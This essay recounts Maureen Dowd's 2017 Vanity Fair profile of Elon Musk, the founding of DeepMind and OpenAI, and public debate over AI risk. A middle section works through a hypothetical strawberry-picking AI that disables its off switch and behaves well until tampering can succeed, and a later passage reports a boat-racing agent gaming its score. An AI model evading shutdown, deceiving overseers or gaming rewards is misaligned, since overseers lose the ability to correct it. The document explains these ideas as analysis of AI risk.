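# Maureen Dowd's 2017 Vanity Fair Profile of Elon Musk and His Fear of AI

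## Musk, DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI, 2012 to 2016

"Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse," by the New York Times opinion columnist Maureen Dowd, is a profile of the entrepreneur Elon Musk that Vanity Fair published online in late March 2017. Its subject is Musk's fear that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. Dowd also asked other people in the technology industry what they thought of that fear. Clancy (2017), in *Why Elon Musk Worries About Artificial Intelligence*, recommended the article to Fortune's readers partly as a guide to those people's views.

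Dowd's profile matters more to the history of a technical argument than most magazine profiles do, because the people in it owned or ran the laboratories they were arguing about and had argued mostly in private, at dinners and birthday parties. In 2017, outsiders had few ways to follow the dispute except through journalism like this.

Musk ran the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist, game designer and former chess prodigy, co-founded the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010. Larry Page was a co-founder of Google and, for most of these years, its chief executive. Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that backs young companies. In 2015 he founded the laboratory OpenAI with Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman and others.

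They disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a human can, which did not yet exist. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every such task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future.

### Musk, Hassabis and the sale of DeepMind

Hassabis and his two co-founders set out to build AGI at a time when few investors cared about it. They found their first major backer through a small circle of people who worried about AI's dangers, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on more than 80 interviews. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher in that circle, introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, and Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million.

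Thiel's fund had also invested in SpaceX, and in 2012 Hassabis met Musk at a conference the fund organised. Over lunch at the SpaceX factory, Hassabis told Musk that AI belonged on the list of catastrophes that a Mars colony was supposed to protect humanity from. Musk's biographer Isaacson (2023) writes in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* that Musk sat silent for almost a minute, and then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. Hassabis spoke to Isaacson about the visit, and Metz and colleagues reported much the same conversation, so this part of the story seems undisputed.

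*Complaint* (Musk, 2024), the filing that opened Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI, gives a shorter version of the meeting. It also contains much of what is commonly repeated about these years, but it needs careful handling because it is one party's case, written by lawyers to win. OpenAI's lawyers called it "frivolous" and its allegations fictitious (Fortune, 2024). The emails Musk's side quoted are better evidence than the narrative around them.

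A few weeks after the lunch, Musk described DeepMind to Page, a friend of more than ten years at whose house he often slept. That may have been a mistake from Musk's point of view. *Book review*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, summarizes Sebastian Mallaby's March 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*. According to that summary, Musk bragged to Page about his stake in DeepMind, which possibly helped prompt Google's interest in buying the company.

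By the end of 2012, Google and Facebook wanted to buy DeepMind. Hassabis had always told his staff that it would stay independent, but large companies had begun to offer AI researchers more than he could pay. Google had just paid $44 million to hire the Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton and two of his graduate students. Metz and colleagues found that DeepMind's founders set two conditions for a sale: no military use of their technology, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists to oversee any AGI they built. Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout but refused the conditions, and DeepMind was sold to Google for $650 million.

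At the end of 2013, Musk learned that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise money for their own bid. During a party in Los Angeles, Isaacson wrote, the two men spent an hour in an upstairs closet on Skype, trying to talk Hassabis out of selling to Google. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him. They failed to stop the sale, and Google's purchase became public in January 2014.

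It is less clear why Hassabis said no. According to the LessWrong reviewer, Mallaby has little on the point. The reviewer thinks the reason was computing power, because Google could credibly promise enough of it, while Musk, without Thiel's backing, might not have been able to raise the money. Mallaby writes that Musk was still bitter a year later, and interprets him as wanting nobody to build AI if he could not build it himself. Musk took to calling Hassabis an evil genius, citing as evidence that Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*.

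Mallaby is independent of Musk but not of Hassabis, the subject of his book. He spoke with Hassabis for over thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' page on *The Infinity Machine* (2026), though he also drew on Hassabis's rivals and detractors. His portrait of a spurned and vengeful Musk is roughly what one would expect Hassabis to remember. Both camps agree that the bid was made and failed.

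### The quarrel with Page

Musk repeatedly raised the dangers of AI with Page, almost obsessively in Isaacson's account, and Page dismissed them. In a widely retold exchange at one of Musk's birthday parties in the Napa Valley, Musk argued that without safeguards machines might replace humans and make the species irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why that would matter. He said it would be the next stage of evolution, and that if a machine could be conscious, its consciousness would be worth as much as ours. He accused Musk of being a "specist" (other accounts have "specieist" or "speciesist"), someone biased towards his own species. Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

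The insult reflects a real disagreement about value. On this account, Page values intelligence or consciousness whether or not it is human, so he need not see a future without humans as a loss. Musk considers that future a disaster. Safety engineering could not settle the disagreement, because a machine that worked exactly as Page hoped might still bring about the future Musk fears.

Accounts disagree on the date of the party. Isaacson put it in 2013. Musk's complaint also gives 2013, but this is weak support because his lawyers seem to have taken the scene from Isaacson's book. The warning to Page that they put in quotation marks matches Isaacson's narration almost exactly. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two people who were there, placed the argument in July 2015, at a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday. Rivlin's *AI Valley* (2025) also gives the summer of 2015. In 2016, Fortune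 still listed Musk and Page among business leaders who were best friends (Fortune, 2023), which at least suggests that no rupture had become public long before then.

The later date looks better supported, but the two men had the same argument many times, and several evenings may be remembered as one. The date matters because Musk has traced OpenAI's founding to the insult. Testifying in April 2026 in his suit against OpenAI, he told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is that Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) called the story "oft-told".

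### Alarm in public, 2014 and early 2015

While these disputes went on in private, Musk was starting to speak in public. Dowd's July 2014 column, *Silicon Valley Sharknado* (Dowd, 2014), opens with the trailer for "Sharknado 2", a television film about a storm of sharks hitting Manhattan, and then turns to "rampaging robots". Musk had just told CNBC that he invested in AI companies to "keep an eye" on them in case of a "Terminator" outcome. Dowd repeated the "Terminator" reference and added other films: "Her" for the flirting machines that the Google engineer Ray Kurzweil was promising, "Blade Runner" for the fate she thought Kurzweil should fear, and "Invasion of the Body Snatchers" for what technology companies were doing with other people's knowledge.

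The column is comic, and it gives its last third to a sceptic, the computer scientist and author Jaron Lanier. He told Dowd that nobody knew how to make a machine that thinks, and that a translation program was a mash-up of work by human translators whom no one had paid. Dowd ends by calling the companies the "real sharks". The column does not simply endorse Musk's fear, but it already contains much of what she would use three years later: Musk as the worried insider, Page and Hassabis in the background, and disaster films as the way into the subject. The later article also repeated Musk's reason for investing in DeepMind, which was to keep a "wary eye" on it, according to Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (2017). Dowd (2023), in *OpenAI, Elon Musk (who's the good guy), and the coming apocalypse*, again began with screen fiction, an episode of "The Twilight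 Zone".

The same month, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a much drier treatment of the subject. He argued that machines might move quickly from human-level ability to far beyond it, and that people might then be unable to correct or stop them. Musk took up the book at once, and in August he wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October 2014, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he called AI probably the biggest existential threat facing humanity and compared developing it to "summoning the demon". The image of a conjuror who is sure he can control what he summons conveys Bostrom's warning but none of his reasoning.

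Bostrom's book had an "outsized" effect on the discussion, according to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), and some people considered it fear-mongering. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed the book for the journal Futures. Many researchers who built AI systems were unimpressed. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that prominent figures in the field thought Bostrom's basic views implausible, or a distraction from nearer benefits and moral problems, at a time when AI could barely guide a robot through a door. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex".

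The open letter of January 2015 was an attempt to find common ground between the two camps. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico and released it on 12 January. It called for research on making AI beneficial and on avoiding "pitfalls", a far milder word than Musk's "demon". Musk, Etzioni and Hassabis all signed it, and Musk gave the institute $10 million that year. Musk's complaint dates the letter to 28 October 2015, apparently through confusion with a separate appeal to the US government that he and Altman began drafting in March, after the January letter was already public. The error is minor, but it is a reason not to rely on the complaint for dates.

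### The safety board and the new laboratory

Altman had become interested in the subject on his own. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The following month he asked Musk about the letter to the government. Musk also made his case to President Obama in person in May. According to Isaacson, he came away thinking that Obama understood the danger but would not act on it.

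Hassabis heard rumours of the government letter and contacted Musk in April. According to the complaint, Musk replied that regulation might speed up AI in the long run, because one great accident without public oversight could lead to a ban on AI research. Five days later Hassabis announced the first meeting of the ethics board that Google had promised when it bought DeepMind. Musk's lawyers suggested a connection but offered no evidence for it beyond the timing.

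The board met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman attended. It was the board's only meeting. In his complaint, Musk called it a façade meant to slow regulation. In Mallaby's account, told from DeepMind's side, Musk and Hoffman came as guests "in good faith", listened to DeepMind's plans, and then used what they had heard to "double-cross" Hassabis by backing a rival.

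Emails that Musk's own lawyers included in the complaint lend some weight to the second version. On 25 May, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project" under Y Combinator, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. On 24 June, he sent a detailed plan for a laboratory that would create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk replied, "Agree on all."

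So Musk had accepted the outline of a competing laboratory some seven weeks before he hosted DeepMind's board. His disappointment with the meeting may have made him more determined, but it cannot have given him the idea. The dates also complicate his testimony that a quarrel with Page led to the plan. If the quarrel took place in July 2015, it came after the plan. If it took place in 2013, it was two years old by the time Altman wrote, and was at best one cause among several.

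The founders gave reasons of their own, some of them good. Isaacson reported that Musk and Altman, at a dinner in Palo Alto, discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by large corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They decided that many would be safer because competing systems would check each other, and this was Musk's case for publishing the source code. The objection is that anyone can then use a dangerous system, and nobody can recall it. Mallaby made this point against today's open models in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, a conversation with Mounk. Mallaby, who is Hassabis's biographer, also conceded that the early talks between Musk and Altman "were all about safety" and being more responsible than DeepMind. In his complaint, Musk raised the further commercial worry that a company that owned AGI would be nearly impossible to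 compete with.

The founders' concern for safety was hard to tell apart from their rivalry with Google, and they probably did not try very hard to separate the two. Metz and colleagues write that Musk acted out of a conviction that Page was wrong and anger over losing DeepMind.

OpenAI's founders incorporated the organization on 8 December 2015 and announced it three days later, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs and Brockman as chief technology officer. They described a nonprofit that would advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its founding certificate committed it to open-source its technology "when applicable", which left it considerable discretion. An unimpressed writer for Fortune (2015) professed no fear of intelligent machines, arguing that people have generally ended up harnessing their technology.

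On the day of the announcement, Musk telephoned Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher who had been wavering, and persuaded him to become chief scientist. Musk testified in 2026 that Page never spoke to him again after that, which conflicts with other dates given for the end of their friendship. According to his complaint, Musk contributed more than $15 million in 2016, more than any other donor. In late February of that year he wrote to Altman and Brockman, "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," and urged them to raise their offers to recruits. A few weeks later DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, which most researchers had expected to take another ten years.

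## What the article reported in March 2017

Dowd's article came out a year after AlphaGo's victory and brought the quarrel between Musk, Page and Hassabis to a general audience. This account of the article relies on reports and summaries by other writers, mostly from 2017. Those writers agree on the main positions but not always on who said what.

### The speakers and their positions

Musk was convinced that AI would eventually escape human control and possibly destroy humanity, according to getAbstract's *Elon Musk’s Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse*, a summary of the article. He feared that well-intentioned people such as Page might unintentionally build something destructive, and that a malign government might get hold of the technology. The worry about Page drew more attention. Musk thought his friend could produce "something evil by accident," Newser reported. LAist's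 *Elon Musk Says Quest For A.I. Will Be 'Most Likely Cause Of'* added that this might include "a fleet of artificial intelligence-enhanced robots capable of destroying mankind."

EVANNEX's *Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from a seller of Tesla accessories, quotes the most speakers, though it mixes Dowd's material with remarks from elsewhere. In it, Musk says his stake in DeepMind had shown him "the rate at which things were improving," which he thought was far faster than people realized. He said most people saw no robots in daily life except maybe a Roomba. Readers had no way to check this insider's impression of the pace. Musk also told Dowd that some of his many talks with Page had become heated, and that a lot of futurists felt "a certain inevitability or fatalism" about machines pushing humans to the margins.

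EVANNEX names Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Henry Kissinger and Sam Altman as people who agreed with Musk that caution was needed. Shane Legg, who founded the AI company DeepMind with Hassabis, was worried too. He thought human extinction would "probably occur" and that technology would likely play a part.

Ray Kurzweil expects humans and computers to merge within a few decades, which he calls the Singularity. He told Dowd, in the version Clancy quoted, that "both the promise and peril are deeply intertwined," and claimed to have been the first to spell out the dangers. He said that fire warmed people but also burned down their houses, and that biologists had written guidelines to control the risks of biotechnology. His position is a serious one, because people have often kept a dangerous technology and learned to manage it. But his examples do not cover the machine Musk fears, one that nobody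 can switch off, because a fire burns out and a biologist can usually end an experiment.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had just left the Chinese search company Baidu, talked more about Musk than about the risk. He found it fascinating how quickly Musk had "inserted himself into the conversation," and said that "he sees accurately that A.I. is going to create tremendous amounts of value." This could be a compliment or a polite hint about Musk's motives. Clancy took it as support for her suspicion, since Tesla's self-driving software and SpaceX's rockets depend on machine learning. But anyone who thinks AI could become powerful enough to end civilization will also expect it to be very valuable, so Musk's commercial interest does not show that his fear is false.

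Newser reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had been "throwing shade" at Musk. EVANNEX quotes him calling the danger "far-fetched" and arguing that slowing down over unfounded concerns would hold back real gains. He told Wired that nobody had rushed to write rules for airplanes before working out how they would fly. This is the best argument against early regulation, because rules for a machine that nobody understands are likely to be bad. But it depends on being able to learn from failures, as engineers could in aviation because each crash killed a limited number of people and left others to study the wreckage. Musk claims that the first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to study it.

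Less polite critics called Musk a "drama queen" and said he was warning about AI to build his brand. His biographer Ashlee Vance disagreed. "Elon is brutally logical," he told Dowd, adding that when Musk played the scenario out in his head, it did not "end well for people." *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) discusses a similar charge, that Musk raises the alarm to increase sales or win the technical race. It answers that he had given $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made the accusation. The donation is decent evidence that his concern was real, though he could easily afford it, and a sincere concern could also have served his interests.

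### How a harmless goal could end in disaster

Musk gave Dowd an example of how this might happen that is more precise than the rest of his language. In the version retold by Chiang (2017) in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an AI is given the task of picking strawberries. As it redesigns itself to work better, it might conclude that the way to get the most strawberries is to destroy civilization and cover the Earth with strawberry fields. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* (2014), Musk used a similar example at a Vanity Fair conference in October 2014, saying that a program for getting rid of spam might decide to get rid of humans. A post from the publisher O'Reilly treats the strawberry picker as Musk's version of Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns the world into paperclips because its only goal is to make them.

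The reasoning behind all of these comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Whatever a system's final goal is, some intermediate steps, which Bostrom calls instrumental goals, help it get there. A system can usually do more with more resources and better software, and it will achieve more of its goal if nobody changes the goal or turns the system off. A designer does not have to put instrumental goals in, because a capable enough planner can work them out.

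Suppose a grower builds a system that ranks its plans only by the expected number of strawberries picked. While the system is weak, its best plans are modest, such as spotting ripe fruit faster. As it grows more capable, it can evaluate more ambitious plans, and those that bring in extra land, water and machinery rank higher because they yield more fruit.

Suppose the system has an off switch. It could pick a million strawberries a day for 100 days, but there is a 10 percent chance that the grower will shut it down before it starts, so its expected harvest is 90 million. If it can disable the switch by giving up half a day's picking, its expected harvest rises to 99.5 million, so it disables the switch. It does this without fear or a grudge against the grower, because its ranking gives no weight to the grower's wish to stay in charge. If the grower would notice the tampering and shut the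 system down, the best plan is to behave well until the tampering can succeed. The result is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests.

The system would not need Musk's fleet of robots either. EVANNEX reproduces Altman's remark that an agent with no body but very good at using the internet would be more powerful than one controlling a sophisticated robot.

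Ted Chiang, a science fiction writer, objected that a truly intelligent machine would have insight. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes him as saying that it "ought to realize" that covering the planet in strawberry fields is in nobody's interest, including its own. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. Facebook "knows" that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, he wrote, because it is made up of people who know that, but it has no incentive to act on the knowledge. Alexander's argument is stronger, because the strawberry picker could predict exactly how much people would hate its plan and still carry it out unless its goal gave their wishes some weight.

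One of Alexander's readers picked out Chiang's second argument in the comments. Chiang wrote that superintelligence is such a vague idea that one could just as well imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician lost in abstract theorems. But the mathematician is less safe than it sounds, since Bostrom had already described a machine that converts the Earth into computing equipment because its only aim is to solve a mathematical problem.

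The argument depends on three assumptions that a critic can reasonably reject: that the machine pursues an open-ended quantity over a long period, that it plans across the whole world and not just a field, and that it becomes strong enough to win before anyone notices the fault. Musk's example explains why such a machine would be dangerous, but gives no reason to think that engineers would build one and no indication of how soon they could.

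### Mars, a rival laboratory and the neural lace

The article connected Musk's fear to three of his projects. One was colonizing Mars, partly so that people would have a "bolt-hole" if AI turned on them. Newser attributes this wording to Dowd, while Daily Caller News Foundation's *Elon Musk* printed it as a direct quotation from Musk. LAist wrote that he had "(half) joked" about it with a colleague. Dowd was probably paraphrasing a half-serious remark by Musk.

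A self-sufficient colony on Mars would be good insurance against a disaster that ruins only the Earth. Isaacson's magazine piece *The control key* (Readly, 2023) lists world war, an asteroid strike and the collapse of civilization as the dangers Musk had in mind before Hassabis added AI. None of these would spread to Mars. According to Business Insider, Hassabis suggested during his visit to the SpaceX factory that a superintelligent AI could follow Musk there. It would probably have a reason to, since a system that gains from more resources would also gain from those on Mars, and the colonists would depend on computers to stay alive. Musk publicly accepted this in 2014, when he said that an apocalypse would "more likely than not" follow people from Earth. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported in 2017 that he thought robots might not follow, but gave no quotation to support it. A colony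 might still help with lesser disasters, such as a war fought with AI weapons, but it would do little against a superintelligent AI, the danger Musk talked about most.

Musk's second answer was OpenAI, which reports of the article described oddly. Newser said it was meant to provide oversight, EVANNEX said it would develop guidelines, and Clancy called it an "ethics think tank" as well as a research institution. A reader of these reports could easily have missed that OpenAI's founders wanted to build AGI themselves.

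Musk again justified this by arguing that many competing systems would keep each other in check. He told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defense against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI," a remark also quoted in Greenspun's *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (2023). Altman told Levy he did not want "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human," a line also quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?* In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values.

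But the defense works best against a human villain. In the strawberry picker example, a grower causes the harm by mistake, and every new group with a copy of the technology could make the same mistake. Other systems can restrain a bad one only if they are roughly as capable, and Musk himself worried about machines that improve themselves very quickly.

Openness could also speed up the race. In *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, Bostrom (2017) distinguishes between kinds of openness. Sharing safety methods, or being open about what a system is meant to do, is plausibly good. Sharing source code and scientific results could narrow the gap between competitors, and then a team that accepts any delay for safety may lose. Armstrong (2016) described a mathematical model of such a race, in which each team decides how cautious to be based on what the others are doing. Extra teams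 and hostility between them can raise the danger. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. This is a simple model, and real laboratories may behave differently. But OpenAI was an extra team, and one of its founders was furious with Google. On Musk's own view of the danger, there was a strong case for publishing safety research and a much weaker one for publishing the most capable systems.

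The third project was the neural lace, a term Musk took from Iain M. Banks's novels for a brain implant that would link people directly to computers. Newser reported that he thought such a link was only a handful of years away. On 27 March 2017, a Reuters story in Fortune, *Elon Musk’s New Startup Wants to Merge Human Brains With Computers*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that he had started a company, Neuralink, to develop the neural lace.

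Musk had said in 2016 that humans could expect AI to leave them behind "by a lot," according to Nautilus' *Will This Neural Lace Brain Implant Help Us Compete with AI?* (2018). He blamed the slow connection between brain and computer, especially on the output side, because a person thinks quickly but types with a few fingers. A faster connection, he said in Dubai, might produce a "symbiosis" and "maybe" solve the control problem. A month after the article, he wrote on Twitter that the aspiration was "to avoid AI becoming other" (Shen, 2017). If the AI is an extension of a person's will, it isn't a separate being that could replace that person.

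This assumes that the person stays in charge, which is in doubt. A faster connection lets someone send more instructions, but it does not enable them to judge plans they cannot understand. If the machine does nearly all the thinking, the human may end up approving whatever it proposes. The link would also run in both directions. Reuters described electrodes that might one day upload and download thoughts, and a machine that could write to a brain could influence the person meant to control it. An implant in one person also would not restrain an AI that someone else had built without a human attached. Implants might help people keep up with machines somewhat smarter than they are, but superintelligence would still require a separate solution to the control problem.

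### A technical dispute told through rich men

The article's title frames Musk's campaign as a holy war, a "crusade" against an "apocalypse," and such framing shapes how readers judge the issue. Dowd described him cueing "the scary organ music," and reports of the article repeated his 2014 line about summoning a demon, with its pentagram and holy water.

Telling the story through personalities was useful because a small number of men were making decisions that might affect everyone. Readers can judge these men's statements better if they know who they are, what they own and whom they resent. Dowd wrote, in a line that EVANNEX quotes, of "a creepy feeling" that the technology companies were experimenting on everyone else like laboratory mice. That complaint about power is fair even if superintelligence never arrives. Personal quarrels also suited part of the subject, because Musk and Page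 disagreed about whether a future without humans would be a loss.

The religious language was less helpful, since it suggests malice. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI* explains that the usual fear is of a machine that treats people as an obstacle, and quotes Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill to build a dam without hating ants. The words "by accident" in Musk's phrase about Page fit this argument, but "evil" does not. Talk of a demon also drew attention away from Musk's most practical suggestion. As Emerj noted, he had called for "some regulatory oversight" at the national and international level, which voters and officials could debate.

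Jaron Lanier, the skeptic in Dowd's 2014 column, had already argued in *The Myth Of AI*, after reading news reports of comments by Musk and Hawking, that AI had become a new religious idea. Talk of demons makes that criticism easy to accept, and a reader who thinks the fear of AI is a religious belief has no reason to work through the strawberry example. The focus on Silicon Valley can also mislead readers about where the theory came from. Alexander pointed out that it came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and from Yudkowsky, and that philosophers and scientists endorsed it before the tycoons did.

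Musk dismissed Jarvis, a program Zuckerberg had built to run his house, telling Vanity Fair, "It's really not AI to turn the lights on, set the temperature." Quartz's *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg can’t agree on what AI is* found a real disagreement behind the remark. Musk wanted to keep the term for a single system that understands and acts, while Zuckerberg used it for any software with some AI in it, and Jarvis was several separate programs linked together. Templeton, in *Elon Musk Says Mark Zuckerberg's Jarvis A.I. Isn't A.I*, thought the remark unfair because Jarvis learned its owner's habits and so met the definition Musk had been happy to use before. Templeton also raised the more important question of how far the technology of 2017 was from anything dangerous. He wrote that Musk's statements tended to skip over that gap, but that Zuckerberg might be underestimating how quickly someone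 could close it.

Doubters got only a limited hearing. Quartz described the article as covering whether "popular male tech figures" believed in a coming AI apocalypse. In the reports, the skeptics are mostly a rival billionaire, a researcher commenting on Musk's role, and unnamed people who thought he was showing off. The strongest doubts at the time came from people who built AI and thought the danger too remote to work on. In 2015 The New Yorker quoted one leading researcher who was no more worried about it than about "overpopulation on Mars." That view challenges Musk on timing and feasibility, where his case was weakest. Much of the argument relayed from the article was instead about whether Musk was sincere. Vance said he was, but even if that is correct, it doesn't show whether Musk was right about AI.

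## How the article was received and what influence can be shown

The first reactions appeared within days. In Fortune on 27 March 2017, Clancy called Dowd's survey of industry opinion "masterful" but wrote, "Methinks Musk doth protest too much." She couldn't tell whether Musk was frightened or putting on a show, and doubted that it mattered, because "he's raising our collective consciousness" either way. His sincerity probably mattered more than she allowed, since readers had to take his view of the pace of progress on trust.

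Other outlets mostly summarized the article, and details changed in the process. Newser attributed the "bolt-hole" line about Mars to Dowd, but the Daily Caller News Foundation attributed it to Musk, in a story with a headline about a "Robot Apocalypse". The wording suggests that Newser was right. The Daily Caller version reads "we needed to colonize Mars," and the past tense is more natural in a writer's summary of Musk's views than in his own speech. The same story quotes Musk as saying that "man has the power to act as his own destroyer," a line from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. Either Musk was quoting Rand or the news service mistook a quotation for his words. The service also printed his 2014 remark about summoning a demon without giving the date, so readers would assume it was new. Other publishers can run the service's stories for free, which makes errors like these easy to spread.

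### The quarrels with Zuckerberg and Pinker

In July 2017, four months after the article, Musk and Zuckerberg argued publicly about AI. In a live video, Zuckerberg called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible" and said he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios". Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that "his understanding of the subject is limited."

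The quarrel was much older than Dowd's article, though a reader could have taken this as a sequel to it. In its June 2018 feature on the "feud over killer robots", The New York Times reported that Zuckerberg had invited Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto on 19 November 2014 to talk him out of his fears about AI. Two Facebook executives and two researchers from the company's new AI lab also came. Yann LeCun, the head of the lab, recalled Musk telling them, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." A few weeks later, Musk called LeCun to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

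On a Wired podcast in February 2018, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker said that if Musk were serious about the threat from AI, he would "stop building those self-driving cars." He added that Musk plainly didn't expect the cars to start mowing people down. Musk replied on Twitter that humanity was "in deep trouble" if even Pinker could not tell narrow AI, such as the software in a car, from general AI with "an open-ended utility function." A utility function is the score by which a system ranks outcomes. An open-ended one always leaves more to gain, as in the strawberry example, whereas a car's job ends when the passenger arrives.

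Morris (2018) sided with Musk in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, calling Pinker's remark "deeply silly". Musk was right to distinguish Autopilot from general AI. But Morris also granted that work on Autopilot might contribute something to general AI, and Pinker could have made a better case on that point. Musk thinks the technology is arriving too fast, yet he hires scarce researchers to advance part of it, and that needs explaining even if his cars are harmless.

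The Times feature gave the researchers who doubted Musk more space than they seem to have had in Dowd's article. At a conference in Palm Springs in March 2018, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks debated the podcaster and philosopher Sam Harris, who feared that an arms race would leave no time to make superintelligence safe. Brooks told him, "This is something you have made up." Oren Etzioni then took the stage and argued for three minutes that AI systems were too limited for the worry to make sense. He said it was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

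The same feature described an experiment that counts slightly against him. OpenAI had trained a system to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points, and the system collected them by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. Nobody was in danger, and the system had no goals beyond the game. But it maximized the score it was given instead of racing as its designers intended. Musk's strawberry picker has the same fault on a vast scale. Hassabis thought both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views were extreme.

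### Whether the article set the pattern

Prominent people's warnings about AI were in the press before Dowd wrote about them. In May 2014, two months before her "Sharknado" column, Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and a fourth author used the film "Transcendence" to warn readers of The Independent about intelligent machines, according to a University of Nottingham blog. By December, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), comments by Musk and Hawking, along with Bostrom's new book, had "the media buzzing". The 2018 Times feature resembles Dowd's article in covering moguls, slights and robots, but it never mentions her. It relies on Bostrom's book, Musk's tweets, the 2014 dinner and a private meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, two months before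 Dowd's article came out.

Research on news coverage supports this. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) collected the more than three million articles that The New York Times published from January 1986 to May 2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was and marked any particular hopes or fears in it. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, and both kinds increased sharply after 2009. The share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control more than tripled from the 1980s. The fear was still uncommon, with 231 mentions in thirty years, and a mention counted even if only one worker marked it. The data end ten months before Dowd's article, so it cannot have caused the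 rise, though they may include her 2014 column.

In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, Neri and Cozman (2020) studied Twitter data from 2007 to 2018, using a theory of how public statements and news coverage amplify a risk in people's minds. They found that people on Twitter came to associate the risk of AI mostly with existential risk, and that this association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. They concluded that the cause was experts taking public positions rather than any actual disaster. Musk gave his "demon" speech in October 2014, at the start of that quarter and more than two years before Dowd's article appeared.

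Musk's expertise on AI is open to question. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, followed warnings by "prestigious commentators" in the press from 2014 to 2018 and traced their influence on government policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US. Galanos considered the commentators' knowledge of AI "questionable" and found that AI experts were largely missing from the debate. A later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, singled out Hawking and Musk. The criticism fits those two well but the wider group less so, because Russell co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, and DeepMind's Shane Legg, who thought human extinction probable, was building the technology.

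Galanos wanted more AI experts in policymaking, which might well have produced calmer documents. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 possible developments in AI. The experts consistently saw less risk and more benefit. They know more about the technology, but their careers in it may also influence their views.

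None of these studies can isolate the effect of one article. To do that, a researcher would need to compare its readers with similar non-readers, or find a change in coverage that nothing else explains. The second method is nearly hopeless because news of Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink broke in the same week and could have caused any jump in talk about Musk and AI. Galanos comes closest to showing influence by tracing statements into policy, but that work covers five years of warnings by several famous people.

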